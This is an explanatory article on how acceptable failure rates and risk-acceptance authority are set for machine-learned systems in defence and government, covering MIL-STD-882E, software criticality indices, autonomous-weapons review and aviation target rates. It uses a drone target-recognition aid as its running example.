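# Setting acceptable failure rates for AI in defence and government systems

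## What an acceptable failure rate is

An acceptable failure rate is the highest frequency of wrong behaviour that an organisation will allow in a system under stated conditions of use. Engineers have long set such limits for the physical parts of aircraft, reactors and weapons. Setting them is harder for learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include a network that finds vehicles in drone footage and a program that compares faces at a border post with a watchlist. Such software routinely makes mistakes, so anyone who wants to use it in a weapon, an aircraft or a police search has to say how often it may fail, show that it fails no more often than that, and find an official with the authority to accept the remaining risk.

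The failure rate is how often a system behaves wrongly per hour, per use or per input. Engineers call the limit on this rate for a given hazard the target rate, while civil aviation uses the term "quantitative safety objective".

### Hazard, risk and residual risk

The vocabulary comes from system safety, the branch of engineering that looks for ways a system could do harm before it does. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event causing death, injury, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. That event is a mishap, or in ordinary speech an accident. Severity is how much harm a mishap could do, probability is how likely the mishap is, and risk combines the two. Under the department's scheme, an improbable mishap that could kill and an occasional one that makes someone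 miss a day's work both count as medium risk.

A mishap is unintentional by definition, so the damage a weapon is meant to cause does not count as one. A missile causes a mishap if it hits a friendly vehicle, but not if it destroys the target its operator chose.

Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation will bear to reach its objective. Someone has to decide it, because it cannot be calculated from facts about the machine. The Department of Defense accordingly defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The authority's decision concerns the residual risk, which is the risk left after all safeguards. *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000) called this "residual mishap risk" and required the appropriate authority to accept it. The 2012 edition does not define that phrase, but it still requires an authority to accept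 the known risks before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to them. The department amended the standard in *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).

### From a wrong output to an accident

A model error may not cause a system failure, and a system failure may not cause an accident. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a car that must halt at stop signs. A machine-learned component checks each camera image for a stop sign.

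If the component reports a sign where there is none (a false positive), the car may brake unnecessarily, but this error cannot make it drive through a junction where it should have stopped. If the component misses a real sign (a false negative) but marks its answer as doubtful, the rest of the car can still act on the warning. Kläs and colleagues count a safety violation by the component only when it misses the sign and gives no warning, and in their example the probability of this must be below 0.002. Even then the car may stop, because it can combine several sources of information, and a stored map might show the junction. If the car does drive through, the system has failed, but whether there is an accident depends on the traffic on the other road.

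Each of these events has its own rate, and people who quote "the error rate" often don't say which event they mean or what they divide by. The limit in the stop-sign example applies to images that contain a stop sign. If one image in a thousand contains a sign and the model misses 1% of the signs, it misses a sign in one image in a hundred thousand. The second rate is a thousand times lower, although both describe the same model.

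### Parts that wear out and programs that do not

Engineers had two ways of dealing with failure before learned systems arrived. One applies to hardware, which fails at random because metal fatigues, contacts corrode and parts vary in manufacture. Nobody can predict which pump will seize next month, but the failure rate across thousands of pumps is steady enough to record. Engineers combine the failure rates of the parts, often in a fault tree (a diagram of which failures together cause which others), and compare the result with a target. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the civil aviation target for a failure of minor severity as one in a thousand per flight hour.

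Conventional software does not wear out. Its faults are design faults, present from when the code was written, and they cause the same wrong action whenever exactly the same circumstances recur. Engineers call these failures systematic, in contrast to the random failures of hardware. The Department of Defense considers the probability of a software failure "difficult at best" to determine and rules out historical data as a basis for it. Its standard instead prescribes a level of rigor, which is a set of analysis and test tasks that grows with the severity of the possible harm and the software's control over the hardware. Civil aviation takes a similar approach. Pai explains that developers follow a stricter process for finding and correcting mistakes where a failure would do more harm. The process is meant to give justified confidence that the software is correct, but it does not produce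 a failure rate.

Not every standard follows this second tradition. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) contrast the aviation software standard DO-178C, which warns against inferring a failure rate from a software level, with the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing of software.

### Why a learned model fits neither

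Pai describes a frozen model, meaning a trained model that no longer learns in use, as deterministic. Like conventional software, it gives the same response whenever it receives the same input, whether that response is right or wrong. It does not wear out, and neither running it again on the same image nor running a second copy will correct an error. In *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems* (2013), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Chu and colleagues assume that identical channels running the same software fail together when they receive the same input. A fleet of drones carrying one model has the same weakness.

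Hardware failure rates are based on physical decay, so they do not apply to machine learning. Process rigor alone is also of limited use. It works for a conventional program because a reviewer can check each line of code against a written requirement, but nobody can write the requirement for "there is a car in this image" in terms of pixels. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that the data specify what a learned component should do, and that this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect data for every possible input. Even for small grey images of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits.

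The general sources of error are known, but no one can list in advance which inputs a model will get wrong. Training data have gaps and labelling mistakes, and training tends to favour common cases over rare ones. A model may also rely on an irrelevant feature; the National Academies committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Mathematical proof helps only to a limited extent, because the available methods cover narrow classes of disturbance and do not scale to large networks. The committee advises designing systems on the assumption that learned perception will never be perfect.

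### A rate for something that does not fail at random

What makes a failure rate meaningful for such a model is that the world chooses the inputs. The model's response to each one is fixed, but which input comes next is uncertain. Pai defines the probability of failure accordingly. In simplified notation:

P(failure) = Σ p(x) · e(x), summed over all inputs x

Here p(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and e(x) is one if the model errs on x and zero otherwise. The sum adds up the probabilities of all the inputs the model gets wrong. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum, as in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). Software engineers call the distribution p the operational profile.

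A model can have a probability of failure even if nothing in it is random. Chu and colleagues illustrate an operational profile with an input that is 0 on 30% of occasions and 1 on the other 70%. Under that profile, a program that always fails on 0 and never on 1 has a failure probability of 0.3. If the two frequencies were swapped, the same program would have a failure probability of 0.7.

Pai's formula counts every incorrect response as a failure, but for a given hazard, e(x) should count only the errors that can contribute to it, such as the unmarked misses of stop signs. Some learned systems, including language models, may choose their outputs partly at random, so they can succeed on an input once and fail on it another time. For these systems, e(x) becomes the probability of failure, and the rest of the definition is unchanged.

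A failure rate describes a model under particular conditions of use. For example, a model that looks for vehicles in images from a border camera might err on 1% of images by day and 10% by night. At a post where 90% of the images are taken in daylight, the failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. At a second post, which relies on the camera mainly after dark, 20% of the images are taken in daylight, and the rate is 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.2%. The second post has more than four times the failure rate of the first with the same software, so a certificate stating a rate of 1.9% would be badly wrong there.

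An authority can also use the failure rate it will tolerate to work out how a system may be used. If the system fails on 10% of night images and 1% of all others, an authority that will tolerate 5% overall must keep night images below about 44% of the total. This is why engineers state a system's operating conditions along with its failure rate. These conditions, which they call the operational design domain, are the places, weather, targets and users for which the system is approved.

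An average also does not protect everyone equally. A patrol that goes out only at night faces the 10% failure rate, whatever the overall figure. That 10% is itself an average over moonlit and moonless nights, rain and clear air, so it can change even if the share of night images stays the same. The National Academies committee describes the same effect in medicine, when a hospital adopts an imaging system trained on a university hospital's very different mix of patients. The error rate rises if cases that were rare in training are common at the new hospital.

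The sum needs a separate term for use outside the approved conditions. For the stop-sign detector, Kläs and colleagues take public streets in Germany as the intended scope, but the car may cross into France. Nobody can test representatively for everything outside the scope, so they assume the component always fails there. If 0.05% of its use falls outside the scope, that accounts for a quarter of the allowed 0.2% failure rate, and the component can fail at most about 0.15% of the time on German streets. The assumption is harsh, but developers lack the evidence to justify a milder one.

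### Should software have a failure probability at all?

Many safety engineers would reject this line of reasoning from the start. Some hold that a program does not "fail", because nothing in it changes when it produces a wrong result. Others hold that a program is either correct or incorrect, so its reliability is one or zero. Daniels and Tudor make the fullest version of the case. They point out that the usual statistics treat each run of a program as a toss of the same coin, with two possible outcomes and the same chance of success every time. They accept the two outcomes but reject the constant chance for most software, because programs carry memory from one run to the next and depend on an environment that keeps changing.

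Their first example is a program with a counter that wraps round to zero after 65,535 and then produces a wrong output. It passes 65,535 tests in a row, which makes everyone confident, and then fails on the next run. Their second is a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a fault by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day. On this view, a failure rate computed from past runs is worse than no number, because people believe it.

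Littlewood and Strigini, in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, and Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, both criticised the paper. Ladkin replies that the examples do not meet the conditions for using the coin-toss model, so they cannot count against it. That seems right. If the counter's value is treated as part of the input, then by the definition the program fails once in 65,536 runs over long use. The 65,535 successes misled people because they were not a random sample of the states the program would meet. But engineers have to know the counter exists before they can sample it properly, and Daniels and Tudor are surely right that they often miss such dependencies. Their examples undermine careless estimates of the failure probability, but not the concept itself.

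The nuclear industry had the same argument earlier. The National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) reports that the usual answer to the claim that software cannot fail at random is that the randomness comes from the inputs. One researcher had called the regions of input that trigger a fault "error crystals"; the software fails when its inputs enter one. More practically, the committee argued that an analyst who dislikes software probabilities and leaves software out of the fault tree has in effect given it a failure probability of zero. It therefore preferred including an uncertain figure to ignoring software failures. It also concluded that analysts can put bounds on such figures much as they do for other rare events, with random testing and expert judgement, though one member, Nancy Leveson, did not concur with this conclusion.

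An expert panel that Brookhaven National Laboratory later convened for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also agreed that software failure is "basically a deterministic process" and that we use probability to describe it because our knowledge of that process is incomplete.

Even aviation's refusal to set numerical requirements for software errors rested more on doubts about measurement than on principle. *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, quotes the explanation given in the predecessor of DO-178C. Its drafters tried to develop such requirements but gave up because the available methods did not provide enough confidence "at the level required for this purpose". They left applicants free to propose a reliability model and justify it.

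Learned models have reopened the debate over whether software can have a failure rate. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, Pai (2023) reported that the joint committee drafting aviation guidance for machine learning had split along the same lines as before. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepted failure rates for learned models in a concept paper on machine learning, which Pai thought inconsistent with its position that software has no failure rate.

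The inconsistency is easier to defend than it looks. Kläs and colleagues argue that learned components should be treated differently because faults are likely to remain in them however carefully they are built, and because good techniques exist for estimating how often those faults will show up. A third reason is that the targets for learned components can be high enough to test. A test on 100,000 labelled images can check a target of 0.002 failures per stop sign, whereas the most demanding targets for conventional safety software are far too low to verify with any practical test. The objection still has force as targets for learned components approach those levels, and it applies in full whenever someone applies a measured rate to a new version of the model or a new place of use without measuring again.

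## Classifying the harm and finding who may accept the risk

Before engineers can decide how often a system may fail, they must assess how much harm a failure could do, and someone must have the authority to accept the remaining risk. The US military uses MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), for both. In its eight-step procedure, a programme documents its approach to safety, identifies the hazards, assesses the risk of each, chooses safeguards, applies them, verifies that they work, obtains formal acceptance of the remaining risk, and manages that risk for as long as the system is in service.

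For example, a target-recognition aid might analyse video from an armed drone and mark the vehicles it classes as enemy armour. The hazard is that it marks a friendly vehicle, and the mishap is a strike that kills that vehicle's crew.

### Severity, probability and the risk matrix

The department sorts mishaps into four severity categories. Meeting any one of the criteria is enough.

| Severity | Harm to people | Financial loss |
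|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put at least three people in hospital | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness costing at least one working day | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness costing no working day | Under $100,000 |

Each severity level has separate criteria for environmental damage. The recognition aid is rated catastrophic because its error could kill someone. Catastrophic is the highest category, so an aid that could cause one sentry's death gets the same rating as one that could cause a strike on a full troop carrier.

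Probability has five levels, plus a sixth, "eliminated", for hazards that no longer exist. An appendix offers the figures below as guidance. A programme with no usable data relies on verbal descriptions instead, such as "unlikely, but possible to occur in the life of an item" for a remote mishap. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

| Probability | Example figure | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
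|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A hazard that could kill is always rated at least medium risk unless the designers remove it. The probability bands are also uneven in width. "Remote" covers a thousandfold range, so lethal hazards with probabilities of one in 2,000 and one in 900,000 both count as serious risks.

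The department allows probability to be measured against several denominators, including missile firings, flight hours, years of service and the life of one item, and the choice can change the risk level. Suppose the recognition aid leads to a strike on friendly troops once in 100,000 uses. Measured per use, the mishap is remote and the risk is serious. If each drone uses the aid 2,000 times in its service life, the chance of at least one such strike per drone is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^2000, or about 2%, which makes the mishap probable and the risk high. A fleet of 500 drones would have an average of ten such strikes over its service life, although the aid's failure rate per use is the same. Programmes must document their numerical definitions of probability, so a reviewer can at least find out which denominator they used.

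### Who signs

MIL-STD-882E leaves the choice of officials who may accept each level of risk to the Department of Defense's acquisition instructions. According to a 2012 briefing to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a component acquisition executive (the senior buying official of a military service) accepts high risks, a programme executive officer (who oversees a group of related programmes) accepts serious risks, and the programme manager accepts medium and low risks. An NDIA (2005) briefing on the previous edition gives the same assignments. In 2020 the department moved its engineering rules into a separate instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), so a programme starting now should look there for the current assignments.

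Before the official accepts a serious or high risk, a representative of the users must formally concur. This representative has a rank comparable to the official's and comes from a command that speaks for the people who will operate the system or be exposed to it. The official can still refuse the risk after the representative concurs.

The matrix and the ladder together give a programme an incentive to underestimate how likely a hazard is. If it rates a lethal hazard as occasional, the acquisition executive has to sign. If it rates the hazard as remote, the programme executive officer signs, and if improbable, the programme manager can. The manager is also answerable for cost and schedule, and the manager's own programme produces the estimate. Years of failure records constrain that estimate for a mechanical part, but there may be little to constrain it for a new learned model.

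The 2012 briefing describes a risk acceptance as valid for a given configuration, set of operating parameters and environment. By that rule, a model needs a new acceptance if it is retrained or used in a new theatre.

### The edition in force

The Department of Defense issued Change 1 in September 2023, and standards catalogues still listed it as the current edition in June 2026. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that it added a definition of civilian harm and included the mitigation of such harm among the requirements that a programme has to identify. Civilian harm matters for a recognition aid, which can mistake a civilian lorry for a target as easily as it can a friendly tank. The plan behind the amendment had also called for safety reviews to consider features such as aborting a weapon after launch. None of the changes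 that Hales lists concerns AI, and according to a 2023 briefing to the NDIA, the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning.

The department has considered replacing the standard. A joint working group reviewed 31 civilian standards and found one plausible substitute. It rejected that standard in December 2022, partly because it had no mandatory risk matrix and did not require approval before people were exposed to a hazard. The group then examined the department's existing standard and found 62 gaps, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E*. If the department approves a revision, edition F will come out first, followed by edition G. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the Army's Aviation and Missile Command, listed AI and machine learning among the topics for edition F. Until edition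 F appears, programmes have to classify learned systems with rules the department wrote for conventional software.

### The software route

Those rules replace probability with the software's degree of control, because the department does not trust estimates of how often software fails. Safety engineers ask how much authority the software has over dangerous hardware, and whether anything else can intervene before someone gets hurt. They use the answers to place each software function in one of five control categories. The category and the severity of the possible harm together determine a software criticality index, in which 1 calls for the most work.

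| Control category | Position of the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous hardware with no assured way for anyone or anything to intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
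| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs another party to complete its command, or informs critical decisions; redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous hardware and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

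The index sets the level of rigor. At index 4, the programme tests the function specifically for safety. Index 3 requires in-depth safety testing and analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. Index 5 requires none of this work.

A function at index 1 may be acceptable once the work is complete, because the index does not measure risk. If the work is incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to system risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing tasks or seek formal acceptance of the risk at that level.

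For conventional software this is a real choice, because developers can complete the missing analysis with more money and time. Nagy and Sivapragasam, writing for the Navy's ordnance safety authority in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021), doubt that it is one for learned models. Code analysis at index 1 includes coverage testing, in which engineers show that each condition in the program can by itself change the outcome of a decision. A trained network has hardly any such conditions, because its code is mostly multiplication and addition and what it has learned is stored in millions of numerical weights. They conclude that probably nobody could complete the full set of tasks for a learned function that might cause a catastrophe. They also question what design analysis would mean when the developer has only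 a limited understanding of how the network works, which is a problem at index 2 as well.

If they are right, a programme using a learned model cannot finish the tasks, so the penalty always applies. The index then effectively becomes a risk level and also determines who has to sign for the risk. New tasks written for machine learning could restore the choice between finishing the tasks and taking the penalty. The later discussion of safety arguments covers such tasks.

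Nagy and Sivapragasam found no fault with the earlier part of the method. Severity, category and index are the same whether or not a function uses AI. They added a test for which functions need special treatment. A function qualifies if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, or from a sample smaller than the population it will be used on. Even a line fitted through a scatter of points can qualify. For a function that qualifies, they would have the programme justify using a learned function at all and document whether a person or conventional software could check it.

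### The recognition aid, acting alone and advising

If the drone fires at whatever the aid marks, and nobody can intervene in time, the aid is classed as autonomous. Autonomous control and catastrophic severity together give index 1. If the full set of tasks isn't completed, the risk is high, and the acquisition executive has to accept it.

Now suppose that the aid only draws boxes on a screen and an operator decides whether to fire. The aid then seems to count as an "influential" function, which has index 3 when the severity is catastrophic. At that index, incomplete work is only a medium risk, and the programme manager can accept it. This one change in the system's description has moved the decision down two levels of authority.

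The definitions do not support that reading. The influential category covers "safety-related" information, a term the department reserves for mishaps of marginal or negligible severity. Information that bears on a possible death is "safety-critical", and software that supplies it for critical decisions belongs in category 3 at best. Nagy and Sivapragasam also read the standard to mean that category 3 is the safest such software can reach for a catastrophic hazard, which gives index 2. The catastrophic cell in the influential row then applies only to software much further removed from firing a weapon, such as a program that counts vehicles in last week's images for a planner.

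Even category 3 requires several redundant and independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition. An operator who looks at the same video as the aid is one mechanism at most, and not a very independent one, since fog or a bad camera angle will mislead both. A feed of friendly units' reported positions would be another, and so would a second sensor that works on a different physical principle. If the operator is the only safeguard, the aid fits the semi-autonomous category better, and for a catastrophic hazard that category has the same index as full autonomy.

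| How the aid is used | Category | Index | Risk if tasks are incomplete | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires with no chance to intervene | 1 | 1 | High | Acquisition executive |
| Advises; the operator is the only safeguard | 2 | 1 | High | Acquisition executive |
| Advises; several independent safeguards | 3 | 2 | Serious | Programme executive officer |
| Advises; classed as "influential" | 4 | 3 | Medium | Programme manager |

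So putting a person between the model and the weapon does not, by itself, lower the index. The wording leaves some room for a safety board to take a more lenient view of what counts as an independent mechanism, but an appendix to the standard supports the stricter reading. It gives example criteria for rating a known software defect by how many interlocks or human actions, such as an operator's decision, remain between the defect and a catastrophe. The risk is high with none left, serious with one, medium with two and low with three.

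### When the person cannot check in time

All of this assumes an operator who is able to catch the error. The category definitions make the same assumption. Semi-autonomous software must allow time for intervention, and in category 3 the safeguards must be able to respond "within any time-critical period". (For displays that need an immediate reaction, the standard's wording has it that the time available must not exceed the time required. The drafters evidently meant the reverse.)

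Another illustrative example shows how easily the assumption can fail. An aid marks 600 vehicles in a ten-hour shift. A proper check against the video, the map and the positions of friendly units takes four minutes, so one operator can check 150 of them. Suppose that 2% of the marks are wrong and that a proper check catches 90% of errors. The shift then contains 12 errors, and checking every mark would leave about one. If the operator checks a quarter of the marks and approves the rest on sight, about nine errors get through. The aid is in effect acting alone on three quarters of the marks, however the system is described, so category 1 is the correct classification.

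Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The section on design covers the separate question of how well people catch machine errors when they do have time.

The department ranks procedures and training as the least effective kind of safeguard, below design changes, engineered devices and warnings, and advises against relying on them alone where a mishap could be catastrophic or critical. A programme that only trains its operators to be careful would therefore be relying on the weakest kind. A weapon that cannot fire until the operator has completed a check has a much stronger safeguard, because an engineered device enforces the delay. So does a system that limits how many vehicles the aid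 may mark in an hour. Both measures slow the system down, and speed is often the reason for buying the aid.

It makes some sense to assign a less critical index when a person is involved. If every lethal function stayed at index 1, developers could not improve its rating by adding safeguards. Nagy and Sivapragasam consider reducing the safety significance of AI software the most effective way to increase confidence in it, short of new methods of analysis. The lower rating is fair when it reflects safeguards that the programme has built and timed. The category also needs to be reassessed whenever the function's surroundings change. The department advises repeating the assessment when an existing function joins a larger system of systems. For example, a recognition aid that at first only drew a box on a screen may later steer a gun turret.

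### How Army aviation is adapting the method

The Army's Aviation and Missile Command must certify that equipment is safe for soldiers before the Army releases it to them. According to Mutuel, the command's safety office thinks the current requirements are probably unsuited to AI. By 2024 the office had started rewriting its software safety regulation, including the steps that set severity, control category and level of rigor, but had not finished the new criteria.

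The command sorts AI by how it shares work with people. Level 1A augments a person's abilities, and level 1B helps a person reach a decision. At levels 2A and 2B, people and AI cooperate or collaborate. At level 3A the AI makes decisions that a person can override, and at level 3B nobody can override them. Mutuel expected applications for release at every level up to 3A. The recognition aid would be level 1B if it gave advice, and 3A or 3B if it fired by itself. The scale makes finer distinctions about teamwork than the control categories do, but a 1B label does not show how much time the person has to decide.

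The safety office's more substantial change is to the hazard analysis that comes before any rating. It supplements the usual methods with system-theoretic process analysis, which treats an accident as a failure of control that may occur even when every part works. Analysts begin with the losses that matter to each group with a stake in the system, including non-combatants. They then map who or what controls what, look for control actions that would be unsafe in context, and work out how each could come about. A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and all four apply to the decision to fire on a marked vehicle:

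- The operator does not fire, and a real enemy tank reaches friendly troops.
- The operator fires, and the vehicle is friendly.
- The operator fires too late, after the tank has driven in among civilian traffic.
- The operator goes on firing after the crew has surrendered.

Only some of these involve a model error. Such an analysis would also identify the overloaded operator in the previous example, although the aid performs to specification and the operator follows the rules. A fault tree could easily miss that case because nothing has broken. Mutuel describes the technique as an avenue but "not a complete solution".

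The command also wants to assess equipment and its operational use together, as "composite risk", instead of largely separately as it does now. The units that receive a system would do more of the monitoring. This is sensible for learned systems, because their failure rate depends heavily on where and how people use them. But it makes it less clear who should accept the combined risk, since acquisition officials accept the risk of equipment and commanders accept the risk of operations.

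### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Under MIL-STD-882E, the authority to accept a risk depends on the level of risk. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, adds a requirement for senior approval that depends on what the weapon does. The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed platforms that people operate remotely. Only autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, need this approval, and they need it twice unless an exemption applies. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research official.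 The exemptions include some defensive weapons that an operator supervises. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 edition added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to support the reviews, but imposed no major new limits on development.

These officials rank well above a programme manager, and a low estimated probability of a mishap does not exempt a weapon from their review. But the same claim as before, that the operator decides, can exempt it, because a weapon that engages only targets chosen by an operator is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review. If that claim is true only on paper, it can weaken the safety rating and also let the weapon avoid the review.

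The definitions are now in dispute. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June 2026, the president ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. In a letter to the secretary of defense a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, favours a wider definition that treats the software linking sensors to weapons as a weapon system. The directive already covers a recognition aid on an armed drone, but a wider definition could also make the aid subject to the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the existing terms instead.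 The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026, so a programme should confirm which text applies before it relies on the 2023 definitions.

### British defence and US civil agencies

The UK Ministry of Defence set out a broader scheme in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. It covers AI across defence, including software unrelated to weapons. Teams rate their project's risk, including ethical risk, and higher ratings require more senior approval. Each major defence organisation also has a designated senior officer for responsible AI. A recruitment tool that treats applicants unfairly could therefore reach a senior official in Britain, whereas it would hardly register under MIL-STD-882E because it causes no injury or physical damage. The broader scheme is less precise, however, because ethical risk ratings have no equivalent of "one in a million", so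 two teams can disagree about a rating and have no measurement to settle it.

US civil agencies work under memo M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It covers much police and border work, but not AI in national security systems. The memo uses a single risk category, "high-impact", for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Every high-impact use must meet the same minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Agencies had a year to make their existing uses comply or stop them. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system, but must justify the waiver in writing.

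The phrase "principal basis" works better than the military categories for decisions that a human makes in name only. If a border officer formally decides whether to detain a traveller but nearly always follows the face-matching program, the program's output is still the principal basis of the decision, so the system remains high-impact. The officer's presence is one of the conditions for using the system and does not lower its classification.

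## Choosing the target rate for the whole system

A risk matrix ranks hazards but does not give engineers a failure rate to design to, so a programme still has to choose one. Civil aviation has well-documented target rates, and many of the military ones are derived from them.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner equipment, gives a maximum average probability per flight hour for each severity of failure.

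| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

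The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that roughly 10% of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. They found it impractical to check that total by analysing every hazard and adding up the results. So they assumed that an airliner's systems could fail catastrophically in at most 100 ways, and gave each an equal share of the total, which came to one in a billion.

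Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from a different accident rate, about four per million hours in the 1970s. Ten per cent of that is four per 10 million hours, but the target was set at one per 10 million to improve on the record. The accident rates in the two accounts differ fourfold but lead to the same target, so the choice of a round number probably mattered as much as the statistics. The target has lasted, and the International Federation of Airworthiness reports that European regulators plan to apply it to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas.

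The FAA has kept the Concorde values because airliners designed with them have had an acceptable safety record, but it warns against relying on them alone. They are not goals for the accident rate, and a calculated probability of one in a billion means little if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA also does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates it to be, with narrow exceptions for failures that are physically implausible or that do harm only in extremely rare conditions. The safety record therefore reflects the values combined with backup systems and engineering judgement, and it does not justify applying the values alone to a learned system.

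### Military aircraft and drones

Military authorities accept higher rates. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Instructions for the Compilation of Technical Specifications for Military Aircraft* (2012) sets a limit on the combined probability of all catastrophic failures, then divides that limit by the number of failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe. If a programme has no estimate of that number, the ministry supplies one. The table gives the results per flight hour, with the ministry's formulas worked out for drones of 60 kg and 1,000 kg.

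| Aircraft | All catastrophic failures | Assumed conditions | Each condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large civil airliner, adapted for military use | 1 in 10 million | 100 | 1 in a billion |
| Purpose-built military aircraft with a crew | 1 in a million | 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Drone of 4,000 kg or more | 1 in a million | 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Drone of 1,000 kg | About 1 in 150,000 | 50 | About 1 in 7 million |
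| Drone of 150 to 750 kg | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in a million |
| Drone of 60 kg | 1 in 40,000 | 10 | 1 in 400,000 |
| Drone under 15 kg | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 |

NATO's *AEP-83* (2014), a draft standard for light drones, has the same limits up to 150 kg. Since nobody is on board, the limits mainly protect people on the ground. NATO sets an even looser limit, around one uncontrolled crash per 1,000 flight hours, for drones that would hit the ground with less than 66 joules of energy.

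The Italian ministry made the limit stricter for heavier drones because it assumed that the danger to people below grows with a drone's total energy in flight and the fuel it carries. It plotted these quantities for existing drones. Below 150 kg, energy rose in proportion to weight, so the ministry made the limit inversely proportional to weight. Above 150 kg, energy rose faster, roughly as weight to the power 1.36, and the limit falls correspondingly faster between 750 and 4,000 kg. This reasoning determines how fast the limit falls with weight, but it does not justify the level of the limit, such as one crash in 10,000 hours for a 15 kg drone.

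The ministry says some of the assumptions behind the civil figures it uses are arbitrary, including the number of catastrophic failure conditions. It also finds that sorting aircraft by weight and engine can produce bizarre results. On a piston-engined aircraft under 6,000 pounds, each catastrophic failure is allowed a probability of up to one in a million per hour. With a turboprop engine, the limit for the same systems is one in 10 million, and if the aircraft then gains enough weight to pass 6,000 pounds, it is one in 100 million.

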